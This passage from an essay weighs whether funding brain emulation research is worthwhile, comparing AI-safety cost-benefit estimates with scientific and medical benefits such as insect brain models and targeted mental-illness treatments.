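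The 1% estimate for the right scenario is also open to challenge. It is the product of the author's 10% guess for the moratorium and an implied 10% chance that emulations would be useful in a way that cheaper methods aren't. Someone who took the recent calls to slow AI development seriously might raise the moratorium estimate. The estimate for usefulness depends on whether a copied person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system, which the author doubts.

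Supporters can also object that the calculation leaves out other ways the research might help. If AGI doesn't arrive until around 2050, emulation might not need a moratorium. Maps of the circuits behind social motives might also help engineers align designed AI, even if nobody ever emulated a person. The memo's total is so small that even a modest chance of either benefit could add more than the total itself.

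But the calculation also leaves out the possible harm. The same author estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days and calls this negligible, but it isn't negligible next to a benefit of 0.03 basis points. If delaying AGI by a year would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would outweigh the benefit. With the optimistic inputs, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by more than about 41 percentage points for the harm to be larger.

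### The scientific and medical case

A donor who doesn't care about AI safety could still have good reasons to fund the work. Schons now thinks the other benefits of emulation may be greater than any help with AI risk. He compares brain models to pipettes and chromatography, which helped scientists find useful substances in nature. He thinks brain models could similarly help them find nature's solutions to computational problems.

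A fruit fly uses about 0.014 kilocalories of energy in its whole life, which Schons estimates would run a modern AI chip for about a tenth of a second. He also thinks models of honeybees and mosquitoes could be the first to earn back their cost, because honeybees affect 5–8% of the world's crop production and mosquitoes spread malaria and dengue.

In medicine, he hopes models will help researchers choose which neurons or brain areas to target when treating mental illness. He doesn't expect them to replace laboratory drug tests, just as flight simulations haven't replaced wind tunnels. The medical benefits also look more distant than the scientific ones, since even his optimistic date for a mouse emulation is the mid-2030s.

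These arguments don't depend on copying a particular person, on a moratorium, or on a brain's values surviving copying, but work funded on these grounds has to compete with other neuroscience for money. By Schons's count, $100 million is about an eighth of what the world spends on basic neuroscience in a year. Spending that much on an insect programme seems defensible, because recordings and wiring maps from the same 50 animals would be useful to other scientists even if the emulation failed.

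His economic precedents are less convincing. He cites estimates that the Human Genome Project returned 140 times its cost and the Apollo programme seven or eight times. Both are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of the typical return on a large science project. He gives no return for the Human Brain Project, the closest precedent for emulation.

Short AGI timelines also weaken the scientific case. If AI will soon be able to redo most of today's emulation research in months, it could presumably do much the same for a ten-year study of mouse brains. Someone who expects AGI in five years therefore has less reason to fund such a study for its medical results, although insights that arrive sooner would still have value.

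The two kinds of donor would also want different work done. A donor interested in AI safety might follow Byrnes and pay for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, avoid research on how the cortex learns, and keep sensitive results private. A scientific donor would probably want the cortex's learning rules most, and would want the team to publish them.
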